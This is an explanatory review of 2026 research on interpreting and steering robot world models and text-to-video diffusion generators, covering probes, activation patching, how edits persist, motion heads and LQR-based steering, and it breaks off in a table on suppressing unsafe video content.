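A robot policy regularly receives new camera images, which can correct the effects of an edit to its activations. A world model gets no new images while it predicts several steps ahead, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. One edit could therefore change the whole predicted future, or fade after a few steps. Studies from 2026 found that edits copied from the right answer usually last for a while. Edits that researchers worked out from training data lasted well in a small model that receives numbers, but mostly did little in models that predict pixels.

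### What each design lets a researcher reach

World models differ mainly in what they carry from one step to the next. DreamerV3 carries a recurrent state in two parts:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim p(z \mid h_t).$$

The previous state and action fully determine the memory $h_t$. The model then draws $z_t$, a set of discrete choices, from a distribution that depends on $h_t$. When a real frame is available, the model instead draws $z_t$ from the posterior, which also depends on the frame. Separate networks turn $h_t$ and $z_t$ into a picture, a reward and an action. A researcher can read or change both parts of the state, and can measure how unexpected a frame was by comparing the two distributions.

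IRIS uses one network to compress each 64-by-64-pixel frame into a 4-by-4 grid of tokens from a vocabulary of 512, and a transformer to predict the tokens of the next frame. This design is the closest to a language model, with attention heads, a residual stream and a score for every possible next token. But the tokens represent patches of an image, so they have to be decoded before anyone can read them.

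LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict embeddings rather than pixels. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) gives the prediction step as $\hat{z}_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t)$, where $z_t$ is the current embedding and $a_t$ is the action. To predict ten steps ahead, the model applies $F$ ten times, and errors can grow with each step. Researchers can access the embeddings and the activations inside $F$, but they have to train a probe or a decoder to learn what these represent.

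Other models combine these ideas. DIAMOND uses diffusion to generate each frame from the previous four and carries nothing else forward. STORM draws random latents as DreamerV3 does, but keeps its history in a transformer's cache.

This variety makes it harder to run the same experiment on several models. Tools written for language models have no place for an action or an imagined future, so researchers rewrite their probing and patching code for each world model. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, an open-source library meant to make this rewriting unnecessary. Each model needs an adapter with four functions, which encode an observation, advance the state, supply a starting state and draw a sample. Five optional functions cover pictures, rewards, whether the episode continues, actions and values. DreamerV3 has all five, and the image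 model I-JEPA has none. The library can record activations by name and time step, and replay an episode with one activation changed to show how the predicted future differs.

So far, Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated the library in depth only on I-JEPA, which takes no actions as input. Attaching the library without using it slowed the model by 12 percent, and recording everything made each step 6.7 times slower. Some adapters rebuild a published design instead of loading the published weights, so results from them would apply to a different trained network. Researchers using the shared code must still work out where to edit each model, because DIAMOND's four frames have no equivalent of DreamerV3's memory.

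### When a network has learned a world model

Developers can call any network that predicts an environment a world model, whatever happens inside it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition based on the network's activations. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ what the network observes of it, and $f_1$ the network's layers up to some point. The activations there contain a world model if

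$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi$ turns the world into a simplified description and $g$ reads that description from the activations. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner sees a living room through a camera, and $\varphi(w)$ is its position on a floor plan. Both functions must be simple, because a complicated enough $g$ could work out the position by itself. In practice, $g$ is often a linear probe.

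The definition counts a world model as *learned* only if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same answer. Otherwise, the network may just have passed on information that was already easy to read from the input. Perfect predictions aren't enough to qualify a network, since a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe. The definition covers the current state of the world but not the effects of actions, so a network can meet it and still be useless for planning.

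### Probes and edits in Breakout and Pong

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) trained probes on IRIS and DIAMOND models of two Atari games, using true positions from the game's memory as labels. The table shows the highest $R^2$ from any layer for linear probes in Breakout, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
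|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

By Li and colleagues' definition, the paddle's position and the score don't count as learned, because a linear probe can read them from the pixels. The ball's position seems to count, but in IRIS most of this learning happens before the transformer. A probe on the network that produces the tokens already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The pixel baseline is also questionable. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5, but well-fitted probes should score about 0 on such labels, so the baseline probes were probably overfitting.

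In Pong, which has no bricks, the probes did better, scoring 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Scores varied much more between layers in DIAMOND than in IRIS. In Breakout, linear probes for the ball did best at the narrowest part of the network. At one later layer, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a small neural network scored 0.91, so the layer still encoded the ball's position, but no longer linearly.

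Zhang then added each probe's direction to the activations at layer 5 of IRIS and measured the change in the predicted token probabilities. Stronger edits changed them more, with a correlation of 0.97 for both ball coordinates and for the paddle. The paper concludes that IRIS uses these representations, but almost any direction would pass this test. The change was measured as KL divergence, which for small edits of strength $\alpha$ grows as

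$$\text{KL} \approx c\,\alpha^2,$$

where only $c$ depends on the direction. If the strengths are evenly spaced from zero, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is itself about 0.97. Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random directions, or a check that the predicted ball moved the way the edit should have pushed it. The sizes of the effects say more. At the same strength, the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball's.

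Some of IRIS's 40 attention heads concentrate on particular parts of the screen, and Zhang describes them as specialising in game objects. The evidence is each head's average attention to the 16 grid positions, which can't distinguish a head that follows the ball from one that always attends to the same region. Attention can also be a poor guide to which inputs matter. In I-JEPA, Challagundla and colleagues ranked image patches by attention and by integrated gradients, and found no clear agreement between the rankings in three of four layers.

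### When an edit halves at every step

Zhang measured only the next prediction. Suppose a world model stores the speed of a sliding puck as a single number, and friction halves it at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t.$$

Without an edit, the speed halves at each step, from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Adding 4 at the start gives 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75. The difference also halves, from 4 to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and after eight steps it is below 0.02. A researcher who checks only the edited step finds an effect of 4, but the average effect over the next eight steps is about 0.5.

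An edit to one variable can also have a lasting effect on another. If the puck's position increases by its speed at each step, the difference in position grows from 4 to 6 to 7, then approaches 8 and remains after the difference in speed has gone. If the model multiplied the speed by 1.2 at each step instead of 0.5, an initial difference of 4 in speed would grow to about 17 in eight steps.

Fading is correct for this puck because a real one would also slow down. To judge an edit, researchers therefore need to know what should happen after it, including to variables they didn't mean to change.

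### One patch and twelve predictions

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) study a recurrent model of two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a box. The model has a state of 192 numbers and receives noisy positions and velocities instead of pictures. They tried to change one component of one disc's velocity with a single edit, then compared the model's next 12 predictions with the correct ones from a simulator.

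To build the edit, they ran 1,024 training cases with and without the change in velocity and subtracted one state from the other. They kept the $r$ directions $U_r$ that account for most of these differences. A linear formula converts the discs' true state and the requested change into an amount $c$ for each direction, and the edited state is

$$z^* = z + U_r c.$$

The edit failed their tests with one or two directions and passed with four. They then fixed the procedure and repeated it on three newly trained networks. When the discs never touched, the predictions passed every check in 87, 100 and 71 percent of cases, and the third network's rate was too low. When the discs collided, the rates were 91, 92 and 97 percent. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks. The same four directions could also change both components of a disc's velocity at once, and about 90 percent of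 these cases passed, although the formula had been fitted only on changes to one component at a time.

This is good evidence that one small edit can change the future a world model predicts in the intended way. But the setting was easy, because the network had seen trajectories with altered velocities during training, and the formula needs the true state of both discs, which nobody has for an ordinary video. Edits to a disc's position were inconclusive, because the predictions passed the basic test just as often with a random edit or no edit.

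In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) followed the edit after it entered the model. Let $J_k$ be the matrix that describes how small changes to the state at step $k$ affect the next state. A small edit $\delta_0$ then becomes

$$\delta_k \approx J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta_0.$$

For example, if $J_0$ rotates every vector by a quarter turn, an edit of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The edit then has no component along its original direction and lies entirely along the rotated one.

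Similarly, in the disc model, the four original directions held only 0.8 to 13.7 percent of the edit's squared size after one step, depending on the network. Four random directions would hold about 2 percent. The original four, carried forward by the matrices, held 87 to 97 percent after one step and 88 to 98 percent after twelve.

The method partly guarantees these high percentages. The edit starts inside the four directions, so its linear approximation must lie inside the carried-forward version of those directions, and the percentages mostly measure how close to linear the network is for edits of this size. A more useful test restarted the model from the approximated state. Across nine networks, this typically kept 74 to 103 percent of the original edit's improvement, and it also worked in an LSTM, another type of recurrent network. A few steps after the edit, the correction needs a different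 direction, so adding the original vector again probably won't renew a fading edit.

### Ten editing methods in three visual world models

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, tested edits in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM on three tasks: the survival game Crafter, Cartpole (swinging up and balancing a pole on a moving cart) and CoinRun. In each of 229 situations, the model made four predictions without help. The researchers then edited it once, during the next prediction, and let it continue alone. They compared this with an unedited run that had the same actions and random noise. If $q(h)$ and $q_0(h)$ are the quality of the edited and unedited predictions $h$ steps after the edit, then

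$$\text{immediate gain} = q(0) - q_0(0), \qquad \text{sustained gain} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8} \big(q(h) - q_0(h)\big),$$

leaving out any frames they couldn't score. In the puck example, these would be 4 and about 0.5.

The reference edit was ordinary activation patching, with activations computed from the real frame. The other ten methods estimated the edit from training data. They included differences of means, probe directions and a version of Liu and Chen's method. The table gives each task's accuracy gain in percentage points, and the last column shows the best of the ten methods.

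| Model | Task | Reference, immediate | Reference, sustained | Best of ten, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
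| STORM | Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference edit in effect supplies the model with the right answer, so it can't be used for prediction. Its success does show that the edited layers can keep a correction after the edit ends. In one CoinRun case, the edit raised STORM's accuracy on terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 percent. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0 percent with the edit and 61.3 percent without it, so about a third of the gain remained.

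The inferred edits did much worse, even though picking the best of ten for each row inflates their results. The version of Liu and Chen's method had sustained gains between −0.10 and 1.09 points. This is a weak test of their idea, because Yao and colleagues had only 15 to 36 training events per task, compared with 1,024 in the disc study. Of 90 combinations of method, model and task, 68 did worse on the test data than on the validation data, and 25 went from a gain to a loss. Some edits were too small, and others were in the wrong direction.

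To find out what carries an edit forward, Yao and colleagues reset one part of the model to its unedited value one step after the edit. In DIAMOND, resetting the newest frame removed most of the later effect, and resetting the three older frames removed much less. In DreamerV3, the effect remained after a reset of $z_t$ but disappeared after a reset of the memory $h_t$. Their edit had changed only the distribution for $z_t$, so it must have passed into the memory within a step. In STORM, both the latent and the cache carried part of the effect.

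Training one of the methods to improve the four frames after the edit, instead of the edited frame, raised the sustained gain in five of nine cases and lowered it in the other four. The largest increase was for DIAMOND on Cartpole, from 0.32 to 3.24 points. For DIAMOND on CoinRun, the gain fell from 0.39 to −1.17 points.

### The same action in reality and in imagination

A planner proposes actions rather than editing activations, and relies on the model to predict their effects. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested such predictions by giving the same actions to a simulator and to a world model. On Cheetah, a simulated runner, a linear probe measured the runner's speed five steps later from both the simulator's outcome and LeWorldModel's prediction.

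In three trained copies of LeWorldModel, the probe could read the current speed with an $R^2$ of about 0.6. For differences caused by the action, its $R^2$ was 0.13 to 0.20 on real outcomes and −3.4 to −6.3 on imagined ones. The imagined effects were therefore less accurate than assuming the action had no effect on speed.

The predicted change in the embedding was mostly right overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. The part related to speed was wrong, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. To see how both can be true, suppose the real change is (10, 1), the predicted change is (10, −2), and only the second number concerns speed. The cosine similarity is 0.96, but the predicted effect on speed has the wrong sign and is twice as large as the real one.

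The Cheetah result depends on an imprecise probe, which explained at most a fifth of the real effect. On Finger Spin, another simulated task, the probe explained 73 to 79 percent of the real effect. There, two copies of LeWorldModel scored 0.29 and 0.37 on imagined effects, and the third scored −0.87. On Cheetah, five copies of another model, PreJEPA, scored close to 0 on imagined effects, compared with about 0.39 on real ones. Every copy scored lower on imagined effects than on real ones, but the errors were not always extreme.

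Checking how well a model predicts reward may not reveal such problems. Vakalis compared five sizes of another world model, TD-MPC2, on Cheetah. The largest model predicted reward about as well as any of the others, but it made the worst errors in predicting the runner's movement, and its planning performance collapsed.

### Why velocity is harder to recover than position

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, asked whether such models represent simple environments correctly at all. They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states of the environment must have different embeddings, and predicting in the embedding space must give the same result as letting the environment change and then encoding it:

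$$\hat{f}(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).$$

Here $r(s)$ is the embedding of state $s$, $f$ is the real change after action $a$, and $\hat{f}$ is the model's prediction. They measured the second condition with latent rollout consistency, the $R^2$ between predicted embeddings and embeddings of the real frames.

DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel were trained on three simple control tasks, and small neural networks were used as probes to predict positions and velocities from the models' internal states. The probes' errors were 0 to 7 percent for most positions and 3 to 22 percent for velocities, where 100 percent is the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Velocity errors were much higher for models trained on pixels than for models trained on the true state.

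The likely reason is that a single frame shows where things are but not how fast they are moving. To test this, the researchers gave the pixel models the true velocities in CartPole. The table shows consistency after ten steps, in percent.

| Model | True state | Pixels | Pixels and velocity | Velocity error, pixels | Velocity error, pixels and velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 37.9 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
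| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 80.8 | 11.5 | 1.9 |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 10.2 | 1.3 |

Velocity explains much of the problem in TD-MPC2. DreamerV3 got worse, perhaps because it received the velocity only in the distribution it uses when a real frame is available. When TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel were given one frame at a time instead of three, their velocity errors rose to about 130 percent, so the probes recovered no useful information about velocity.

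A world model can fail even when its input contains all the information it needs. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained LeWorldModel on CartPole's true state after scrambling it with a reversible function, which loses no information. The model solved the task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two. Pixels are a complicated scrambling of the physical state too, so even fully visible quantities may be hard to learn in a usable form.

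DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could still solve tasks from pixels when their predictions were poor, possibly because their policy and value networks compensate for the errors. Probes can also fail to detect bad predictions. In a demonstration that used the true simulator as the world model, adding noise to its transitions lowered the reward, but probes still recovered the state perfectly.

### Watching the predicted video

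When a world model outputs its predictions as video, a viewer can see an arm knock over a cup without using a probe. Watching is a good way to catch a vanished object or a wall in the wrong place, but it doesn't show which part of the model produced the mistake. Subtler errors are easy to miss, such as a runner that speeds up when it should slow down, which can look normal unless the viewer has the real outcome for comparison.

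How much the video reveals about the model's state depends on the design. DIAMOND carries forward only its frames, so they show everything that later predictions depend on, apart from differences too small to notice. DreamerV3's pictures are a by-product, and the network that chooses its actions reads $h_t$ and $z_t$ directly, so it can act on information that never appears in the picture.

Each picture also comes from a single draw of $z_t$. Vakalis found that linear probes could reliably read the quantity being studied from DreamerV3's posterior distribution, but not from a sample of it, from $h_t$, or from both together. Even with 1,024 samples, the probes did worse than with the distribution itself. A decoder is nonlinear and may recover more than these probes did, but one video still can't show that the model gave several outcomes similar probabilities.

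To show a JEPA model's predictions as pictures, someone has to train a decoder afterwards, and the decoder can make its own mistakes. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes this problem in a model called LeWAM. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the decoded pictures put the block in the right place but blurred its rotation. This happened with real frames as well as imagined ones, so the prediction step wasn't the cause. The imagined frames also left out nearly all the irrelevant objects. In a lifting task, the pictures sometimes showed such an object in the wrong place, which the paper attributes to the decoder hallucinating. Someone watching only the video couldn't have told whether the decoder or the world model had made the mistake.

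## Video generators in 2026, where motion is decided and how output is steered

A world model predicts the future one step at a time, so an edit to its activations can fade as the prediction goes on. A text-to-video generator denoises all the frames of a clip together over many steps, so an edit has to persist through the later denoising steps instead. Studies from 2026 found that an object's path often takes shape within the first few steps. They also found attention heads that follow motion, but the evidence that particular heads determine motion comes mainly from videos of a bouncing basketball. Two new steering methods removed more unwanted content than their baselines, and both relied on text prompts to find what to remove.

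### From noise to a clip

Wan 2.1 compresses a clip of 41 frames at 832 by 480 pixels into a grid of 11 time slices, each 30 by 52 patches, which makes 17,160 tokens. During training, the model receives a mixture of the compressed video and random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_s = (1-s)\,x_{\text{clean}} + s\,\epsilon,$$

and learns to predict the difference $v = \epsilon - x_{\text{clean}}$. Generation starts at $s = 1$, and each denoising step subtracts a little of the predicted difference. The prediction also gives an estimate of the finished video at any point:

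$$\hat{x} = x_s - s\,v.$$

Suppose one number is 2 in the clean video and 10 in the noise. At $s$ = 0.75 the mixture is 8 and the true difference is also 8, so the estimate is 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2. If the network predicted a difference of 7, the estimate would be 8 − 0.75 × 7 = 2.75. Researchers turn these estimates into frames to preview the finished video, though the early ones are blurry.

Within each denoising step, the tokens pass through a stack of transformer blocks. Leaving out normalisation, each block computes

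$$x' = x + \text{SelfAttn}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{CrossAttn}(x', h), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x'' + \text{MLP}(x''),$$

where $h$ holds the embeddings of the prompt from a separate text encoder. Self-attention lets every patch take in information from patches in all frames, later ones as well as earlier ones, and no other part of the block connects the frames. Cross-attention is the only way in for the prompt. To generate a falling ball, the model needs cross-attention to bring in the ball and self-attention to make its positions in different frames fit together.

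### The verb and the temporal heads

The prompt is the easiest part to test. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) set the verb's embedding to zero in the cross-attention of all 30 blocks of Wan 2.1. X-CLIP, a model that compares videos with text, scored how clearly the motion appeared. The score fell for five of six verbs, most for "push" (by 1.53), and rose by 0.10 for "punch". The text encoder mixes each word with its neighbours, so the other embeddings may still have carried some of the meaning of "punch". Zeroing the verb is a lot like deleting it from the prompt, so the result doesn't locate the part of the network that turns the word into movement.

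Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads*, looked for motion in the self-attention of another generator, CogVideoX. For each head $h$ and each patch $i$ in frame $f$, they found the patch in frame $f'$ that received the most attention and subtracted the positions:

$$D^h_{f,f'}(i) = g\big(\arg\max_j M^h_{f,f'}(i,j)\big) - g(i).$$

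Here $M$ holds the attention weights and $g$ gives a patch's column and row. If the patch at (10, 4) attends most to (13, 4) in the next frame, the displacement is (3, 0), or three patches to the right. The paper compared these displacements with optical flow, a standard estimate of how each part of a picture moves. Heads that attend mainly across frames, which the paper calls temporal, matched the flow better than heads that attend mainly within a frame.

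This evidence is only a correlation, and it is unsurprising because a head that attends mostly within its own frame has little attention across frames to measure. Jung and colleagues then used the heads to copy motion from a reference clip. In the early denoising steps, they adjusted the noisy video until the displacements in the chosen heads matched those from the reference. Motion fidelity was 66.2 with the temporal heads, 63.1 with all heads and 53.6 with the spatial heads. But this procedure changes the video, not the heads, so it would also work with heads that only register motion. The small gap between temporal heads and all heads may also depend on tuning, since raising the number of optimisation steps from 12 to 15 lowered fidelity to 56.0.

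They came closer to a causal test when they disturbed the temporal heads during generation, as part of a method for improving quality. The motion score rose by 15 percent, but image quality also rose by 14 percent and aesthetics by 8 percent. So these heads affect the video, though apparently not its motion in particular.

### Which heads place the ball

Cross-attention is a natural place to look for an object's path, because attention can show where a model puts the things named in a prompt. For still images, *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) used the outputs of attention layers in diffusion transformers to map where each concept appears. These maps were sharper than ordinary cross-attention maps and matched labelled image regions well. But this match is again only a correlation, and a map of where the ball is doesn't show which heads put it there.

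In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. Their main example is a video of a basketball falling onto a wooden floor and bouncing, generated by the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 in 50 steps. They tracked how strongly each part of the video attended to the word "basketball". At the first step, the attention pattern looked like noise. By the third, several bright patches had appeared along the ball's future path, and by about the fifth, most attention heads had settled on the final path.

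For each cross-attention head, they measured how much of its attention fell on the ball's final positions,

$$Q = \sum_p P(p)\,M(p),$$

where $P$ is the head's share of attention at each position and $M$ is 1 where the ball ends up and 0 elsewhere. A head with 30 percent of its attention on those positions scores 0.3. The average over the first ten steps shows how early the head follows the path. They also estimated how much each head contributed to what the prompt adds at those positions, using attribution patching, a fast approximation that avoids rerunning the model for every head.

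Because this is only an estimate, they also ran ablations, setting the outputs of whole groups of heads to zero and looking at the resulting videos. Removing the few heads that followed the path early and contributed a lot made the ball's path collapse. Removing heads that followed the path but contributed little only shifted its starting position slightly. Removing heads that contributed a lot without following the path did not change the motion. So a head can show the path clearly while having little effect on it.

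However, when Li and colleagues removed the heads that scored low on both measures, the ball stopped moving. They suspected the heads in the first two blocks, so they repeated the ablation with those left in, and the ball moved normally. Some heads with no visible path are therefore necessary for motion, even if they don't shape it. The grouping held for most of the other prompts and random seeds they tried.

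### Why the ball hangs in the air

In some of these videos the basketball bounces in mid-air or freezes. Li and colleagues don't blame the heads that place the ball. They trace the errors to self-attention, and specifically to the way it represents position. Wan rotates pairs of numbers in each token's query and key (the vectors that determine attention) by angles that depend on the token's place in the video. For one pair of numbers that would otherwise match perfectly, the attention score between two tokens is

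$$\cos(\lambda\,\theta\,\Delta p),$$

where $\Delta p$ is the distance between them, $\theta$ is a fixed frequency and $\lambda$ is normally 1. With $\theta$ = 0.5 and a distance of 2, the score is 0.54. A real model adds up many such pairs with different frequencies, and on the whole the score falls with distance. A patch therefore tends to attend to the same spot in other frames, which suits a wall better than a falling ball.

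In one failed video, the better position for the ball in frame 14 was ahead at the second denoising step. At the third step, the model largely settled on the ball's position in frame 10, and a position close to that one overtook the better position in frame 14. The ball ended up hanging in the air. This account is based on attention weights, so it is correlational.

Li and colleagues then ran a stronger experiment, reducing $\lambda$ in the vertical and horizontal directions during the first five steps, which makes distant patches look closer. In the example above, a $\lambda$ of 0.75 raised the score from 0.54 to 0.73. On VideoPhy, a set of 343 prompts about everyday physics, the share of physically plausible videos rose from 29.5 to 39.9 percent without retraining. With fine-tuning, it rose from 35.6 to 42.0 percent.

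So the position encoding contributes to the errors, but the change affects all self-attention in those steps, so it can't confirm the explanation about frame 10. The change also required a search for a good value of $\lambda$. Rewriting the prompts in more detail helped more, raising the share to 44.3 percent, and combining the two raised it to 58.9 percent.

### Several answers at once

Some video generators can solve puzzles by showing the solution, such as a dot moving through a maze. An earlier proposal, called chain-of-frames, held that the model works out the answer frame by frame. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the model does this across the denoising steps instead. They mainly studied VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan 2.2 with extra training on visual reasoning tasks.

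Decoding the estimated video at each step often showed several answers at once. A robot took both the upper and the lower route through a maze before one faded, and a rotating shape appeared at several overlapping angles. Such overlaps appeared in 72 percent of 200 examples inspected by hand. They were much more common in VBVR-Wan2.2 than in ordinary generators, so they probably aren't just the blur that any half-finished video would have.

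Their second piece of evidence is weaker. They replaced the whole video with noise at a single denoising step, and the score on a reasoning benchmark fell from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing a single frame with noise at every step did much less damage. But the first edit erases everything the model has produced so far, while the second leaves every other frame intact. The same difference would appear in a video that involves no reasoning, such as one of a waving flag, so we can learn little about reasoning from this comparison.

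A patching experiment gives better causal evidence, though for a simpler task. Wang and colleagues ran the model on two scenes with different objects and copied the activations of one layer from one run into the other. At the first denoising step, copying a single layer between about 15 and 35 (of 40) could reverse which object the model picked out. They repeated this with ten pairs of objects and five random seeds, and the middle layers always had the most influence.

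They also describe self-correction, in which the model starts with a wrong answer and later changes to the right one. Their evidence is a handful of examples. In one, the model narrows four possible end points for a bouncing ball down to the right one, which looks more like choosing than correcting. In another, the first step shows the wrong number of cubes and later steps show the right number.

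In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens. Their benchmark has 27 tasks, and the best model they tested, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100. To get the counts, they decoded intermediate videos from four open models and labelled how the visible answer changed between steps. The table gives the percentage of videos with each label.

| Change in the visible answer | Steps 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–10 | 10–20 | 20–40 |
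|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet recognisable | 69.2 | 41.9 | 22.2 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No change | 17.9 | 49.6 | 70.1 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 90.6 |
| Correct to wrong | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong to correct | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 9.4 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 9.4 |

These percentages are all consistent with a total of 117 videos, which would make 0.9 percent a single video. If so, the models' answers changed from wrong to right about twice and from right to wrong about five times. Answers often changed as late as steps 10 to 20, but nearly always from one wrong answer to another.

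The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues show that several candidates can appear early and that one of them remains. He and colleagues measure what happens once an answer is visible, and they may well have counted a frame with two overlapping routes as unrecognisable. Their table doesn't rule out a search during the first few steps, but it does count against self-correction as a regular ability, and Wang and colleagues report no rate for comparison. A model with extra reasoning training might correct itself more often than the average of four open models, since it gets more answers right. On He and colleagues' benchmark, the training behind VBVR-Wan2.2 raised the score from 21.5 to 41.2, mostly on tasks that resembled the training data.

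They also differ on when the answer is settled. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) reports that in mazes, the route visible at step 5 usually matches the final one, which is consistent with the basketball example. Wang and colleagues put the decisive period at around steps 20 to 30. A rough path may form sooner than the exact answer to a puzzle. The early result matters more for steering, because an edit made after the path has formed may come too late. Similarly, using sparse autoencoders to edit layout in image generators failed once the layout had settled.

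### Eighty-eight million numbers

The usual way to steer a generator is to add a fixed vector at every step. This adds too much if the video is already moving towards the target, and may add too little if it isn't. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback to decide how much to add. Its method, LA-LQR, borrows the linear-quadratic regulator from control engineering, a standard way of keeping a system such as an aircraft near a target without using more force than necessary.

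To predict the effect of an edit on the next layer, the regulator needs the Jacobian, a matrix with a row and a column for every number in the activations. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 uses 5,120 numbers per token, so for a 41-frame clip one layer's activations contain

$$11 \times 30 \times 52 \times 5{,}120 = 87{,}859{,}200$$

numbers. The full matrix would have the square of that, about 7.7 × 10¹⁵ entries. At four bytes each, it would take up about 31 petabytes, and the regulator needs a separate matrix for every layer at every denoising step.

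Hong and colleagues avoid this by following only a few directions. They write 20 pairs of prompts that differ in one feature, such as "a single red vase" and "a single vase", and subtract the activations for one prompt from those for the other. They then compute the 64 directions that capture the most variation in these differences. The projection $P$ onto these directions turns the activation $x$ into $z = Px$, a list of 64 numbers, so the matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The directions themselves still take up about 11 gigabytes per set at two bytes per number, and the model needs several sets.

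Projection can throw away the feature it was supposed to keep. To check for this, they take the average difference $\mu$ between the paired activations and calculate how much of it survives:

$$\rho = \frac{\|P\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

If $\mu$ is (3, 4) and the projection keeps only the first number, $\rho$ is 9/25, or 0.36. In the tests, 64 directions captured a large share of the variation in most layers, partly because 20 prompt pairs and 14 layers sharing a set of directions give only 280 difference vectors to capture at each denoising step.

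### Feedback with a small push

Near a typical run of the model, small changes should behave almost linearly. If $\delta z$ is the deviation from the target and $u$ is the edit, then

$$\delta z_{s+1} \approx A_s\,\delta z_s + B_s\,u_s,$$

where $s$ now counts through all the layers and denoising steps in order. The regulator chooses the edits that minimise

$$\sum_s \left(\delta z_s^\top Q\,\delta z_s + u_s^\top R\,u_s\right).$$

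The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large edits. Suppose a single number is 4 away from its target, with one layer remaining and equal penalties. If the layer would leave the error at 4, the best edit is −2, which leaves an error of 2. If the layer would halve the error on its own, the best edit is −1, which leaves an error of 1. The controller therefore makes a smaller edit when the model is already moving toward the target. It also stops short of the target unless the penalty for missing it is large, so the method only approximates "the smallest change that reaches the target".

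Hong and colleagues work out the best response to any error in advance, as a matrix $K_s$. During generation, they measure the strength of the feature along its direction $v_s$ and compare it with the target strength $\beta_s^*$. The edit is

$$u_s = (\beta_s^* - v_s^\top z_s)\,K_s v_s.$$

If the target is 10, the measured strength is 4 and $K_s v_s$ is (0.1, −0.2), the edit is (0.6, −1.2). If the measured strength is already 10, the edit is zero.

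The method computes the matrices from a run on one prompt and reuses them for all others. To justify this, Hong and colleagues compared the matrices from 20 prompts and found them much more alike than random matrices. This is weak evidence, because each layer passes its input on and adds to it, so all of these matrices share a large common part. The steering results are better evidence that reusing the matrices works.

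In the main experiments, the edit adds one vector of 5,120 numbers to the embedding of every word in the prompt and changes that vector as generation proceeds. Editing the video tokens instead also worked, but it more often overshot and left visible flaws. Both generators were fast versions that need only four denoising steps, which keeps the number of matrices manageable, since a 50-step model would need over ten times as many.

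### Fewer unsafe videos, and larger changes

Hong and colleagues tested LA-LQR on prompts that ask for nudity, gore, copyrighted characters and other unwanted content. They used GPT-4o to check whether each video contained the unwanted content. One baseline, SAFREE, removes unsafe directions from the prompt's embeddings. Another edits the model's weights, and a third uses a language model to pick the words to steer. The table gives averages over five categories for each generator. Similarity compares descriptions of the steered and unsteered videos.

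| Method | Wan 2.1, unsafe (%) | Wan 2.1, similarity | HunyuanVideo 1.5, unsafe (%) | HunyuanVideo 1.5, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36.9 | – | 31.5 | – |
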